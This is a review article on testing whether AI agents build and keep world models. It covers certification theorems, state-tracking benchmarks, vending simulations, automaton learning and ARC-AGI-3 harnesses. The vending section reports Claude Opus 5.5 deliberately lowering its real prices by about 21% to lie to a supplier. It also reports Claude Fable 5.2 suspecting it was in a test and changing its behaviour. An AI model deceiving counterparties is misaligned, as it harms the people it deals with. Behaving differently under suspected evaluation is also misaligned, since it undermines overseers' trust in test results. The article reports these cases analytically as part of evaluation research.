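In *World Models in Pieces*, Lu, Wu and colleagues (2026) object to the demand for uniform competence. They prove that if an agent whose actions depend only on the current state and the goal does worse than the best agent on even one goal, it will fall below any fixed standard on some deeper goal. In the proof, the agent repeats the task it is worse at. For example, if its chance of completing the task once is 95% of the best agent's, its chance of completing it 14 times in a row is less than half of the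 best agent's.

This is consistent with the theorem, which fixes n in advance, but it means a tester can't count on deeper goals to make the recovered model as accurate as desired. Suppose an agent's relative success falls by 1% with each extra sub-goal, so that 1 − δ = 0.99ⁿ. For P = 0.5, the error bound is then smallest near n = 100, at about 0.12, and grows after that.

Lu and colleagues therefore certify one transition at a time. Their bets ask the agent to choose between exactly r successes and exactly r + 1. If its choices are consistent with the true probability, allowing for a failure rate δ below 0.5, the transition passes, and

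|P̂ − P| ≤ 1 / (2(N + 1)(1 − 2δ)) + δP(1 − P) / (1 − 2δ)

where N is the number of tries. With small δ this is a large improvement. For 100 tries, δ = 0.01 and P = 0.5, it limits the error to about 0.008, compared with 0.050 from the older formula. It isn't better everywhere, as the limits for δ = 0.1 show.

| Tries | P | Richens and colleagues | Lu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 0.5 | 0.105 | 0.055 |
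| 25 | 0.01 | 0.021 | 0.025 |
| 1,000 | 0.5 | 0.017 | 0.032 |

For rare events, the new formula gives the tighter limit only when there are enough tries. At P = 0.01 with 100 tries, it limits the error to about 0.007, while the older formula limits it to 0.010. The new formula's second term stays the same regardless of the number of tries, so the older limit is tighter for P = 0.5 at 1,000 tries. When Lu and colleagues compare the formulas, they seem to use the same n in both, although it counts tries in one and sub-goals in the other. This makes the older limit look about 1.4 times as loose as it is.

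The larger restriction is that certification requires the true probability, or a good estimate of it. The tester can therefore use the method to check whether the agent knows how a site works, but not to discover how the site works. That is enough on a mock site. The low errors Lu and colleagues report for certified transitions are also partly a result of their filter, which removes transitions where the agent's choices conflict with the true probability.

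Few transitions pass a strict test. For agents trained on 4,000 random steps in a 20-state world, 26% of the sampled transitions passed at δ = 0.01 with n = 25, and 7.3% passed with n = 100. At δ = 0.15, 53.5% and 40.2% passed. In a 625-state maze, Lu and colleagues placed a key and a door at certified transitions, and an agent fetched the key and opened the door by nearly the best route. When they placed a pen and paper at transitions that had failed the test, the agent wandered and often got stuck in loops. These agents planned with explicit models estimated from experience, so the certified transitions may largely have been in places they had explored.

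Lu and colleagues also prove that if an agent falls short on a set of goals, a tester can construct a false model of the environment in which the same behaviour looks competent. Suppose an agent keeps choosing a refund route that rarely works. It may know this and plan badly, or it may believe the route usually works and plan well from that belief. The tester can't tell which from the agent's choices on those goals, and so needs separate evidence about what it believes.

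### Using the method on a language-model agent

*Affordances Enable Partial World Modeling with LLMs* (Khetarpal, Comanici and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to applying the theorem to language models. Khetarpal and colleagues prove a version for agents that are competent only with actions likely to have their intended result, such as picking up a block with nothing on top of it. Such an agent's policy encodes a *partial* world model covering those actions. In their experiments, they prompt a language model to predict the results of moving blocks on a simulated table, and compare searching over all actions with searching only over those the language model lists as possible. With three blocks, the restricted search found a rewarding state after an average of 2.75 simulations, while the full search found none in four simulations. This shows that a language model can be more useful as a simulator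 when the search covers fewer actions. However, the experiments don't recover a world model from an agent's choices, and they are no evidence that the language model's own decisions follow from one.

To get that evidence, a tester could offer the upgrade bets to a booking agent directly. Language models often choose differently when given the same prompt twice, so the tester would run each bet many times and record how often the agent clicks left. Cifuentes extends the theorem to agents that choose at random, provided δ is below 0.5. The limit is needed because an agent that flips a coin on every bet wins at least half as often as the best agent, but a tester can learn nothing about its world model from its choices.

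The agent also rarely sees the whole state. Nayebi (2026) covers this case in *What Capable Agents Must Know* and replaces worst-case failure with average failure. Nayebi shows that bets at even odds on an event may reveal only whether the agent should think the event more likely than not. To recover the probability, the tester offers a choice between betting on the event and entering a lottery with a known chance of winning, and varies that chance. With K evenly spaced lotteries and an average shortfall of δ̄, the mean squared error is at most 2δ̄ + 1/(4K²). Ten lotteries give a typical error of at most 0.05 for a perfect agent and 0.15 for one with a 1% shortfall. Nayebi suggests using this method on frontier agents.

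The same paper proves that an agent needs memory to fail rarely. Suppose two conversations end on the same screen, but the agent has released seat 12A in only one of them. If the harness shortens both to the same summary, the agent has to bet the same way in both on whether it can still pay for 12A. If the right bet would win 90% of the time in each conversation, the agent wins only 50% on average. This applies only to distinctions that the bets test, so an agent that never has to bet on 12A can forget whether it released the seat without failing more often.

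Bets can also cover actions the agent would normally avoid. *World models of environment, agent and joint agent-environment systems* (2026) distinguishes a model of what any action would do from a prediction of what will happen if the agent acts as it usually does. An agent could predict the results of its usual bookings accurately but be unable to predict what happens when someone cancels halfway through payment.

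Testing every combination of state, action and outcome is impractical. Even a task with 20 states and 5 actions has 2,000 combinations, and each needs several bets, repeated over several runs. The tester would do better to pick a few steps that the whole task depends on, such as holding a seat and paying.

The pattern of answers may be more useful than the estimate for judging coherence. An agent that prefers "at most 2" to "more than 2" should also prefer "at most 3" to "more than 3", whatever it believes about the button. The published procedure stops at the first switch and would miss a later reversal, so the tester should offer every value of k. One reversal between nearly equal alternatives could be noise, but one at k = 8 would be hard to reconcile with any single probability. The switching point should also stay the same when the agent reaches the upgrade page by a different route.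 Comparing routes in this way turns the compression test into a test of choices. Both checks require the site to grant upgrades at a constant rate, because an agent that notices the rate changing between bets will change its answers for a good reason.

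## Testing whether an agent keeps track of a changing world

An agent can know exactly how a booking site works and still lose track of which seats it holds. The upgrade bets would not reveal this, because the site returns to the same page after every request. *State tracking* means keeping an estimate of the current state correct as actions and events change that state. Testing it requires an environment that changes while the agent works and a record of what was true at each step.

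### Dating the first errors

Song and Cai (2026), in *World-Model Collapse as a Phase Transition*, use a simulator that carries out the agent's actions and records the true state after each one. The agent keeps its own written estimate of the state. At each step, one call to the language model reads the estimate and chooses an action. After the simulator responds, another call adds new facts to the estimate and removes outdated ones. The tester then compares the estimate with the truth and dates two failures:

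τ_W = the first step at which agreement with the true state, averaged over the last h steps, is below 1/2

τ_A = the first step at which the agent tries something the true state does not allow

Because τ_W uses an average, a slip the agent quickly corrects does not count. If τ_W comes before τ_A, the agent lost track of its world before it did anything invalid.

Suppose the state of a booking consists of four seats, each free or held, and h is 2.

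| Step | Action | Seats really held | Seats held in the agent's notes | Seats the notes get right | Average of last two steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Hold 12A and 12B | 12A, 12B | 12A, 12B | 4 of 4 | – |
| 2 | Release both | none | 12A, 12B | 2 of 4 | 0.75 |
| 3 | Hold 15B and 15C | 15B, 15C | 12A, 12B | 0 of 4 | 0.25 |
| 4 | Look up luggage rules | 15B, 15C | 12A, 12B | 0 of 4 | 0 |
| 5 | Try to pay for 12A | 15B, 15C | 12A, 12B | 0 of 4 | 0 |

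The estimate fails at step 3, two steps before the invalid payment.

The threshold of one half is lenient. If the agent had recorded the new holds in row 15 and missed only the release, its notes would have stayed right about two of the four seats, so the average would never have fallen below one half. The tester would then have blamed the payment on a bad choice of action, although a false note caused it. In a larger state, a single wrong fact is even harder to notice. Testers can catch such errors by separately checking whether the notes were right about the facts that the failed action depended on.

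### Compounding errors or a limit on load

Even an agent that rarely makes mistakes will often fail at long tasks. If each step succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, and one failure ruins the task, then a task of n steps succeeds with probability pⁿ. For 40 steps this gives:

| Success per step | Success over 40 steps |
|---|---|
| 99.9% | 96% |
| 99% | 67% |
| 95% | 13% |
| 90% | 1.5% |

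Another possibility is that an agent can keep track of only a limited amount at once. Adding passengers and bags to a booking would then have little effect on the agent's success rate until the load reached that limit, when the rate would drop suddenly. Song and Cai compare this to water, which looks the same as it warms until it boils. They argue that accumulating errors should instead produce a fairly gradual decline as tasks get harder.

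The two predictions are less distinct than that suggests. The error rate per step probably rises with the load, and compounding magnifies the change. On a task of about 40 steps, when success per step falls from 99% to 95%, success on the whole task falls from two thirds to about one eighth. This would look like a collapse to a tester who had tried only a few task sizes.

Varying the length of the task better distinguishes accumulated errors from memory load. If errors are independent, doubling the number of steps squares the success rate, so 67% becomes 45%. If load is the problem, extra steps that add nothing to remember should do little harm. GPT-5.6 Sol's drop from 95% to 13% over 64 events in *Grid-Bench* looks more like accumulation, though accuracy fell somewhat more slowly than independent errors at a rate of 5% per event would predict, which would have left about 4%. With only two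 measurements, however, accuracy could also have dropped sharply at some point between them.

### Three simulated worlds

Song and Cai varied *state size*, the amount the agent has to track, and *state dependency*, the number of conditions on the current state that an action has to satisfy. They built three environments. In StatefulPuzzle, the agent moves objects between rooms and containers in a required order. In GraphNav, it looks for a route through rooms whose doors depend on keys and switches. In ToolDAG, it runs tools that need the outputs of earlier tools.

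The main grid combined state sizes of 5, 10, 20 and 40 with dependencies of 1, 2, 4 and 6. Each of the 16 combinations had 100 runs of at most 40 steps. In StatefulPuzzle, Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from 2025, succeeded in every run at size 5. At size 10 it did worse as dependency increased, and at sizes 20 and 40 it never succeeded. In a finer scan at the lowest dependency, its breaking point was a size of about 14. In GraphNav, size and dependency both affected performance. In ToolDAG, higher dependency caused failures even at size 5.

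A constant error rate cannot explain the StatefulPuzzle result. If every run took all 40 steps, 100 successes out of 100 at size 5 would suggest an error rate below about 0.08% per step, and no successes out of 100 at size 20 would suggest a rate above about 8%. The rate would have had to grow roughly a hundredfold while the state grew fourfold. This may overstate the growth, since larger puzzles probably take more steps to solve. A tester repeating the experiment should confirm that a perfect player can solve the largest puzzles in 40 steps.

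Song and Cai then looked at runs near the point of collapse in which both kinds of failure occurred.

| Environment | Model | Runs | Estimate failed first | Same step | Action failed first |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| StatefulPuzzle | Claude Haiku 4.5 | 82 | 78% | 22% | 0% |
| StatefulPuzzle | GPT-4o mini | 67 | 75% | 24% | 1% |
| GraphNav | Claude Haiku 4.5 | 76 | 72% | 25% | 3% |
| GraphNav | GPT-4o mini | 61 | 71% | 26% | 3% |
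| ToolDAG | Claude Haiku 4.5 | 88 | 76% | 22% | 2% |
| ToolDAG | GPT-4o mini | 73 | 73% | 25% | 2% |

In all six rows, the estimate failed a median of two steps before the first invalid action. On average, the notes agreed with 79% to 88% of the true state three steps before that action, and with 37% to 46% by the time it occurred. Each agent's notes may have failed suddenly rather than gradually, because sudden losses at slightly different times would also produce a smooth decline in the average.

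This order is expected because the model chooses its actions by reading the notes, so a false note must come before any invalid action it leads to. The result shows that invalid actions rarely followed accurate notes in these runs, but it doesn't establish that the false notes caused the invalid actions. A researcher could test this by replacing the agent's notes with the true state partway through a run and checking whether the invalid actions stop.

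The sudden drops also may not generalise far. Song and Cai chose StatefulPuzzle for their confirmatory experiments because it was the only candidate that passed a pilot test, which required, among other things, a drop of at least 20 percentage points between neighbouring levels of dependency. Because they selected the environment partly for its steep drops, their results don't show how common such drops are. Task length also had a significant effect on success, which suggests that errors accumulate as well.

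Song and Cai claim that stronger models reach the breaking point later. Their estimates don't support this well: 18.9 for GPT-4o mini, 15.6 for the larger GPT-4o, 14.0 for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 9.8 for Llama 3 70B. All four models are well behind those of late 2026. Because the state is stored in written notes with a fixed format, each breaking point depends on the harness as well as the model, and a different way of keeping notes might change it.

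### Events in the right order

The final state of a world can be correct even if the events that should have produced it never happened. *World Agent* (Chen, Zhang et al., 2026) tests for this by putting a language model in charge of a simulated world. The model receives a story in instalments and has to make each event happen through tool calls, while a program stores the results. In one example, a courier brings a card to a gate and a guard uses it to open the gate. The story may leave out the courier handing over the card, but the model has to include it. A model that simply opens the gate reaches the right final state but skips the events that should have caused it.

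The benchmark therefore has two main scores. *Completion* is mostly the share of required events that the model carried out, along with any objects and actions it had to define and any prohibitions it had to respect. *Relation* is the share of required links between events that hold. A causal link holds only if all the causes and the effect took place, and

latest end of any cause < start of the effect

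The 31 stories come in three levels of difficulty. At the easiest, the world already contains the objects and the actions characters can perform. At the middle level, the model has to define the actions itself. At the hardest, it starts with only a map.

All eight models ran the same nine stories at each level. Their completion scores ranged from 0.69 to 0.81 and their relation scores from 0.51 to 0.74, with Qwen-3.8-Max best on both. Both scores fell from one instalment to the next at every level. On average, models satisfied 68% of causal links at the easiest level and 36% at the hardest. Causal links were the weakest component for seven models at the easiest level and all eight at the hardest, but at the middle level seven models did worst at defining the necessary actions. Chen and colleagues' claim that causal links are the weakest component for every model therefore holds only at the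 hardest level.

Models do poorly on causal links partly because a link can be satisfied only if all its events take place. If a model carries out each event with a probability of 80%, independently of the others, it can satisfy at most 64% of links between one cause and one effect, even if it never gets the order wrong. With two causes, the maximum is 51%. Missing events also lower scores on timing checks, which need at least two events, but a causal link may need more. To measure how well a model understands the order of causes, a tester would have to score only the links whose events all took place.

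The comparison has other weak points. A language model judged which events happened, and it may have made mistakes. Five of the eight models ran only the nine stories, which Chen and colleagues had selected because they best separated the other three models. Many of the models were cheaper versions, such as GPT-5.6 Luna and Gemini 3.8 Flash. Running DeepSeek v4.1 Flash in a different harness barely changed its scores. Chen and colleagues take this as evidence that the fault lies in the model, though they tested only one model in two harnesses.

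In a separate part of the benchmark, models predict how a world will change. A prediction counts only if it names both the thing that changes and its new value. The F1 score drops for both missed and invented changes. When models knew the detailed rules but received no feedback, their score fell from 0.68 for the first stretch of time to 0.44 for the last. With only a rough description of the rules, it fell from 0.27 to 0.04. When models with a similarly rough description saw the true changes after each action, the score fell only from 0.43 to 0.39.

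This is good evidence that errors build up when an agent works from its own predictions, and that observing the world again largely prevents this. However, the models that received feedback also had a shorter span to predict, only as far as their next decision. When asked to predict 48 time units ahead, they scored about 0.15 even with feedback.

### A year with a vending machine

Business simulations test agents on longer and messier tasks. *Vending-Bench* (Petersson, 2025) had language models run a simulated vending machine, and every model had some runs that went badly wrong. Agents misread delivery schedules, forgot orders, or got caught up in irrelevant problems, and they rarely recovered. These failures did not clearly coincide with the model's prompt reaching its maximum length, so Petersson concluded that memory limits were probably not the cause. However, this is evidence only against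 a limit on prompt length, and an agent could have too many things to track while its prompt was still half empty.

Current models do much better on the successor, Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2*. An agent starts with $500 and has one simulated year to make as much money as it can. It finds suppliers, negotiates by email, restocks the vending machine and has tools for notes and reminders. Suppliers may cheat, deliver late or go out of business. A full run takes 3,000 to 6,000 messages. Andon Labs reports that the best models use their tools at a steady rate all year. This shows that they keep working, but not that they have an accurate picture of their stock and orders.

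An agent's final bank balance doesn't show whether it kept track of a changing world. 新智元's *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026), a Chinese news item from November, reports on a benchmark in which models run a vending machine for a year. Gemini 4 Carbon finished with $16,484 and GPT-6 Astra with $15,515, while Claude Fable 5.2 came twelfth with $9,628. Fable 5.2 suspected that it was in a test and recalled details of how the benchmark sets demand for each product. When a supplier closed, it suspected a trap. It placed only small orders, so it lost the wholesale discount, and it bargained weakly, paying 40% more for the same goods.

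Fable 5.2 correctly believed it was in a test, and its caution may have been a coherent response to that belief. But Andon Labs attributed only part of the poor result to caution, and 新智元 also mentions a weak memory. The $9,628 balance combines the effects of all of these, so nobody can tell from it how much the agent lost by forgetting things.

The agents' emails provide more direct evidence. Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that models "misremember prices all the time". Andon Labs therefore calls a false statement a lie only if the true figure was in the model's prompt at the time, or if the model's reasoning shows that it made the number up. For example, Claude Opus 5.5 multiplied the prices it had paid by about 0.79 and told a new supplier that its previous distributor had charged these lower prices. It could do this only because it had the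 real prices. Because an agent may misstate what it knows, its statements to others are poor evidence of its world model, and testers should compare its private notes with the truth instead.

### Real businesses and software

As in simulations, results in real-world tests don't directly measure how well an agent tracks state. In Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench*, agents invent and run real online businesses. Faisal (2026), in *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours*, reports that Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4 Neon each ran five businesses with $1,000 per business, and that all 15 lost money. Astra came first with no sales and an average loss of $89 per business, while Fable 5.2 made 11 sales but lost an average of about $203. A ranking by profit can favour an agent that does little, and so has little to keep track of, regardless of how well it would track a busier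 company.

Software tasks allow finer scoring. In the November 2026 results in Android Developers' *Leaderboard Archive*, Claude Sonnet 5.5 fully solved 40% of 30 Android programming tasks, although its completion rate, which measures how close each run came to a full solution, was 81%. Errors spread evenly across each task could produce a similar gap, so the gap alone doesn't show that the agent loses track of the task near the end. For example, if each task had four equal parts and the agent got each part right 81% of the time, independently, it would fully solve 43% of tasks.

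Results from work at a real organisation are even harder to interpret, because an agent could fail through poor judgement as easily as through losing track of its work. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) gave six models tasks from the research group Epoch AI, and none met the standard Epoch expects of an employee.

A tester could get the missing measurement from the vending simulation, which has a true cash balance, stock level and set of open orders at every moment. Once a simulated week, the tester would copy the run, ask the agent in the copy for all three, and compare its answers with the true values. Using a copy keeps the question out of the original run, where it might prompt the agent to check its records and correct an error it would otherwise have acted on. The answers would also help distinguish orders the agent has forgotten from those it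 remembers but has decided not to pursue.

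## Testing whether an agent can learn the rules of an unknown environment

The agents in the vending simulation already knew roughly how a shop works, but an agent that meets an unfamiliar system has to find out its rules by experiment. Suppose a booking site has an unlisted rule that a third hold cancels the first. The agent holds 15B, 15C and 20A, lists its seats, and finds that 15B is free again. The site may allow only two holds, it may forbid holds in different rows, or the hold on 15B may have expired. The agent could test this by quickly holding three seats in one row. If the first hold disappears again, only the two-hold limit remains of these explanations.

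An agent that starts without a world model has to learn one as well as use it. To do this, it has to choose actions whose results will tell its hypotheses apart, keep those results in its prompt or notes, and revise its hypothesis when a result contradicts it.

### Membership and equivalence queries

In the simplest version of the problem, a learner knows the possible inputs but not the deterministic finite automaton (DFA) that responds to them. The learner can ask two kinds of question. In a *membership query*, it asks whether the DFA accepts a particular string of inputs. In an *equivalence query*, it proposes a complete DFA and asks whether that DFA accepts the same strings as the hidden one. If not, the learner receives a counterexample, a string that only one of them accepts.

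In 1987 Dana Angluin published L*, an algorithm that uses these queries to find the smallest correct DFA. It keeps a table with a row for each string it has tried and a column for each continuation. A cell contains 1 if the DFA accepts the string followed by the continuation, and 0 if not. L* treats two strings with identical rows as leading to the same state, which is the Myhill–Nerode idea limited to the continuations tried so far.

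Suppose the hidden DFA accepts strings of a's and b's with an even number of a's. L* starts with the empty string, ε, as its only state and its only column. It queries ε and the two strings one step away, a and b. The answers are 1, 0 and 1, because ε and b contain zero a's and zero is even. The row for b matches the row for ε, but the row for a does not, so L* adds a as a new state and queries the strings one step beyond it, aa and ab.

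| String | Accepted? | State |
|---|---|---|
| ε | 1 | ε |
| a | 0 | a |
| b | 1 | same as ε |
| aa | 1 | same as ε |
| ab | 0 | same as a |

Every step from a known state now leads to a known state, so L* can build a DFA from the table. Reading `a` switches between the two states, reading `b` leaves the state unchanged, and ε is the accepting state. An equivalence query confirms that this DFA is correct, so L* finishes after five membership queries and one equivalence query.

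If the hidden DFA had instead accepted strings whose number of a's is a multiple of three, the five answers would have been 1, 0, 1, 0 and 0. L* would then have proposed a DFA that accepts only strings without a's. This DFA fits all five answers but wrongly rejects aaa, which is a possible counterexample. L* adds aaa and its beginnings to the table as states. The strings a and aa have the same entry, 0, but adding another a to each gives aa, which is rejected, and aaa, which is accepted. L* adds a column for the continuation a, which separates them, and finds the correct three states.

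Vazquez-Chanlatte, Elmaaroufi and colleagues (2024), in *L\*LM*, note that L\* needs a polynomial number of membership queries and a linear number of equivalence queries, and that equivalence queries are often impossible in practice. A booking site lets an agent try a series of clicks (a membership query), but it won't confirm a theory of how the site works (an equivalence query). The usual substitute is to check the hypothesis on random strings, which can miss rare errors. A hypothesis that is wrong about 1% of strings passes 100 random checks about 37% of the time.

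Equivalence queries can also greatly reduce the number of queries a learner needs. Suppose a DFA accepts only one string, a ten-letter password made of a's and b's. The DFA has just 12 states, but a learner limited to membership queries may need about a thousand guesses to find the password. A learner that can also make equivalence queries can propose a DFA that accepts nothing and receive the password as the counterexample. L* also works on real systems. Slides from the Topos Institute (2022) list models it has recovered of a Visa debit card and of the Windows 8 version of TCP, a network protocol.

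### Language models against the classic algorithms

*Can LLM Agents Infer World Models?* (Menaged, Lior and colleagues, 2026) tested whether six language models could find hidden DFAs of different sizes, using tools for both kinds of query. Two algorithms run for comparison, L* and the later TTT, solved every problem.

The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, solved 85% of the problems with four or five states. Gemini 3 Flash, which reasoned at only some steps, solved 15%. GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and Llama 3.3 70B ran without a reasoning mechanism and solved none with four or more states. No model solved more than 25% of the problems with eight or nine states. Reasoning probably helps, but the models differ in other ways too, so the comparison doesn't isolate its effect. The six models tested, which also included DeepSeek V4 Pro, all predate GPT-6 and Claude Fable 5.2.

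On the largest automata, Gemini 3.1 Pro's successful runs took about 45.8% more queries than TTT. This figure is probably based on only a few successes, since the experiment had 480 runs, or 80 per model. It also excludes the queries the model used in runs where it failed to find the answer.

Menaged and colleagues trace the failures to query planning, the use of evidence and the construction of hypotheses. To separate bad planning from bad reasoning, they passed the answers each failed model had collected to three standard algorithms that infer a DFA from a fixed set of examples. They attributed a failure to the model's reasoning if at least one algorithm found the hidden DFA, and to its query planning if none did. Planning failures dominated among the weaker models and were proportionally fewer among the stronger ones.

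This test is useful, but it doesn't show exactly what the evidence proved. Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues note that infinitely many DFAs fit any finite set of examples. An algorithm that finds the right one has guessed well by favouring small automata, and the model may have had no evidence ruling out the others. Finding the smallest DFA that fits is also computationally hard, so the failure of three algorithms doesn't prove that the evidence was insufficient.

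Models also asked questions whose answers they could have worked out. In one run, the hidden DFA accepted strings containing at least one b, and Llama proposed a DFA that accepts every non-empty string. Llama then received the counterexample aa. Since its proposal accepted aa, the hidden DFA had to reject it, but Llama's next query asked whether the hidden DFA accepts aa. After about 60 steps, roughly 20% of queries were redundant even for DeepSeek V4 Pro, which did best on this measure. Menaged and colleagues report 0% for the classic algorithms, although in their example TTT asks about a counterexample it has just received.

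Gemini 3.1 Pro relied heavily on equivalence queries. In 92.5% of the problems it made more of them than the hidden DFA had states, which the classic algorithms never do. L* also proposes a larger DFA each time, whereas in every run Gemini at least once proposed one that was no larger than the last. This shows that Gemini wasn't copying L*, but it isn't necessarily a fault. In the problem that Llama handled clumsily, Gemini proposed "accepts nothing", then "accepts everything", then the right answer. The first two proposals have one state each, but Gemini needed three queries in total, while L* needed six. A better measure of coherence would be whether each new hypothesis fits every earlier answer. Gemini's strategy would be much less useful on a real site, where nobody supplies counterexamples.

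### Games without instructions

The games in the ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) have no stated rules or goal. A player sees a grid of 64 × 64 coloured cells, chooses an action, and sees the next grid. Each game has several levels with the same rules. In the foundation's tests, people could solve all the games.

Players also have to learn efficiently, because every action counts towards the score. If a typical person finishes a level in h actions and an agent finishes it in a actions, the agent's score for the level is

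min(115, 100(h/a)²)

An unfinished level scores 0, later levels count more, and a game's score cannot exceed 100. An agent that takes twice as many actions as a person scores 25, and one that takes ten times as many scores 1. A very low score can therefore mean either very slow learning or complete failure.

When the benchmark appeared in March 2026, every frontier system scored below 1%, according to *GPT-6 Astra scores 62.7% on interactive reasoning benchmark* (Buntz, 2026). Most of the later scores in the table come from *Tycho* (Lehmann, Aioanei and Vahdati, 2026), which took them from ARC Prize's leaderboard. Both GPT-6.2 Astra scores come from ARC Prize, as quoted in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (Mowshowitz, 2026). All of these scores are for a set of games that ARC Prize has not fully released.

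| Model | Date | Standard harness | Provider's own context management |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | March 2026 | 0.5% | – |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | July 2026 | 7.8% | – |
| Claude Opus 5 | July 2026 | 30.2% | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | November 2026 | 70.3% | 100% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | November 2026 | 81.2% | – |

Mowshowitz's review of Claude Fable 5.2, *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*, gives the model's standard score as 79%. ARC Prize's *Results* lists 97.72% for the same model without naming the harness. The difference may come from the settings.

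The gap between the two columns comes mainly from how the harnesses handle context, and has little to do with a model's ability to work out rules. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* explains that the standard harness carries forward only the notes a model keeps, while the other also preserves its hidden reasoning between calls and shortens long conversations. At the same "high" reasoning setting, switching from the standard harness to the other raised GPT-6 Astra's score from 54.8% to 99.9%. The weights were the same, so the model must have been losing evidence or conclusions it needed later when it ran on the standard harness.

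François Chollet, who created the ARC benchmarks, accepts that providers may use different settings if they report them and the costs clearly, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*. This is reasonable when judging whole systems, but the standard harness is better for comparing how well networks choose their own notes.

GPT-6 Astra's visible notes show part of its world model. In one game it used a shorthand it had made up to record the level, the direction of a rotating hub and the lengths of several arms. It wrote plans in the same shorthand, such as extending one arm to length 3 and then shortening another. With its hidden reasoning preserved, it used fewer actions than the typical person on 96% of levels.

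Gary Marcus, a long-standing critic of language models who has argued for symbolic world models, welcomed this in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra* (2026) but said nobody knows how robust the ability is. ARC Prize itself notes that the games have fixed rules and definite goals. An agent may not have either on a booking site where other customers are buying seats.

### Hypotheses written as programs

An agent can also write its hypothesis as a program and test it. In Tycho, the system Lehmann and colleagues built for ARC-AGI-3, the agent writes a Python program with four main functions. The first sets up the state from a level's first grid, and the second updates it after each action. The third draws the grid that the state should produce, and the fourth determines whether the player is still playing, has finished the level or has lost.

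A checker replays the recorded actions through the program and compares the predicted grids with the real ones. When they differ, the agent can see which action the program got wrong. When they match, a planner can use the program to search for a series of actions that should finish the level, so the agent can try many routes without taking any real actions.

In one game, the player had to use moving pistons to get coloured pieces past barriers. In GPT-5.6 Sol's program, every piston extended downwards, and a search of all 6,888 reachable states found no solution. The agent then supposed that a piston extends away from the surface it is attached to, which allowed a solution. The first action of the new plan also tested this idea by showing which way the pistons extended. In its notes, the agent treated the claim that a piston could carry a piece upwards as unproven until the twelfth action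 confirmed it. The agent finished the level in 45 actions, compared with 132 for a typical person.

Lehmann and colleagues measured what the program adds by running Claude Opus 4.8 on the 25 public games under four conditions. In one, the model had no program. In two others, it decided when to work on a program, writing it directly in one and delegating it to a second model in the other. In the last, the harness called the second model automatically whenever the program failed a check.

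| Condition | Score | Levels finished (of 183) | Correct predictions by the program | Estimated cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No program | 79.07 | 157 | – | $6,110 |
| Agent writes it | 85.36 | 162 | 13.9% | $7,660 |
| Agent delegates it | 88.49 | 166 | 16.2% | $6,510 |
| Automatic repair | 83.07 | 162 | 88.1% | $9,020 |

The most accurate programs did not produce the best score. Lehmann and colleagues rightly conclude that accurate predictions don't guarantee good play, but their experiment doesn't show that automatic repair is worse than delegation. They ran each condition once, and the 5.43-point difference between these two has a 95% interval from −6.73 to 16.44 when they resample the games. Also, under automatic repair, a working program was available before only 52% of actions, and five games stopped because they reached the limit on model calls.

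It is also unclear how the programs helped under delegation. They were usually wrong, and only about 0.2% of the agent's actions demonstrably matched a plan from Tycho's planner. Writing a program may have helped the agent think even when it didn't use the result.

The biggest improvement was between ARC Prize's standard harness, where Opus 4.8 scored 4.79, and Tycho without a program, where it scored 79.07 on the same games. Tycho gives the agent a complete record of its observations, a workspace and tools for searching them. The comparison isn't controlled, but results from related systems are consistent with it. PRO-LONG, which keeps a searchable log of every action and result and doesn't require a program, scored 94.7 with Claude Fable 5. OPINE-World, which accepts only programs that reproduce the record exactly, scored 78.4 with Opus 4.8, slightly less than Tycho without a program. In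 Rodionov's study of another system, checking the program gave the best results in all four comparisons but cost the most, and requiring a program did not always help.

By November, newer models scored so high that the scores were almost useless for comparing these methods. Lehmann and colleagues repeated the experiment three times with Claude Opus 5.5, Claude Fable 5.2 and both GPT-6.2 models, Astra and Sol. The models finished 1,196 of 1,200 games, and every condition averaged at least 98.68. Automatic repair still reduced the number of actions, by about 5% for the GPT models, 6% for Opus 5.5 and 14% for Fable 5.2, but it cost roughly three to seven times as much as playing without a program. The Claude models almost never used Tycho's modelling tools unless the harness required it, though they wrote their own search code. All four models came out after the games became public, and nobody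 has checked whether the games were in their training data.

### Does winning show that the agent recovered the rules?

An agent can win a game without meeting every rule, just as one that always books two seats can succeed every time without learning what a third hold does. In the first Tycho experiment, the agent that wrote its own programs finished 162 levels, but its final programs reproduced every checked move on only 25 of the 137 levels that could be checked. The agent may have understood more than it put into its programs, so neither its wins nor its programs' errors prove whether it knew the rules.

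ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* examined 160 replays from models that scored below 1%. Lehmann and colleagues list three faults from this review: models noticed what an action did in one place without finding the general rule, mistook the game for a familiar one, and finished a level without learning anything they could use on the next.

Later levels are therefore better evidence than early ones. The last level of one game combined a two-stage translation from level 4 with editable rules from level 5. GPT-5.6 Sol finished it in 24 actions, compared with 146 for a typical person. It would be very unlikely to do that without understanding both mechanics fairly well.

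A program that matches every observation can still be wrong, like the first DFA that L* proposes when the rule is a multiple of three. In a maze game, GPT-5.6 Sol's program had matched every observation so far, and it predicted that the player could safely enter a patrol's square because the patrol would move away. The player survived, but only because the contact destroyed the patrol. A tester who recorded only whether the player survived would have marked the prediction correct. The agent noticed the mismatch on the grid, repaired the program, and used it to find a route to the exit.

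The same game displays the moves left as a bar of 64 cells. If the player starts with M moves and has made n, the bar shows

round(64(M − n)/M)

After one move the bar shows 63 cells, which fits any M from 43 to 127. After two moves it shows 61, which narrows the range to 43–51. The true value is 50, but programs with any of these nine values match the bar so far, and they predict different times for the player's loss.

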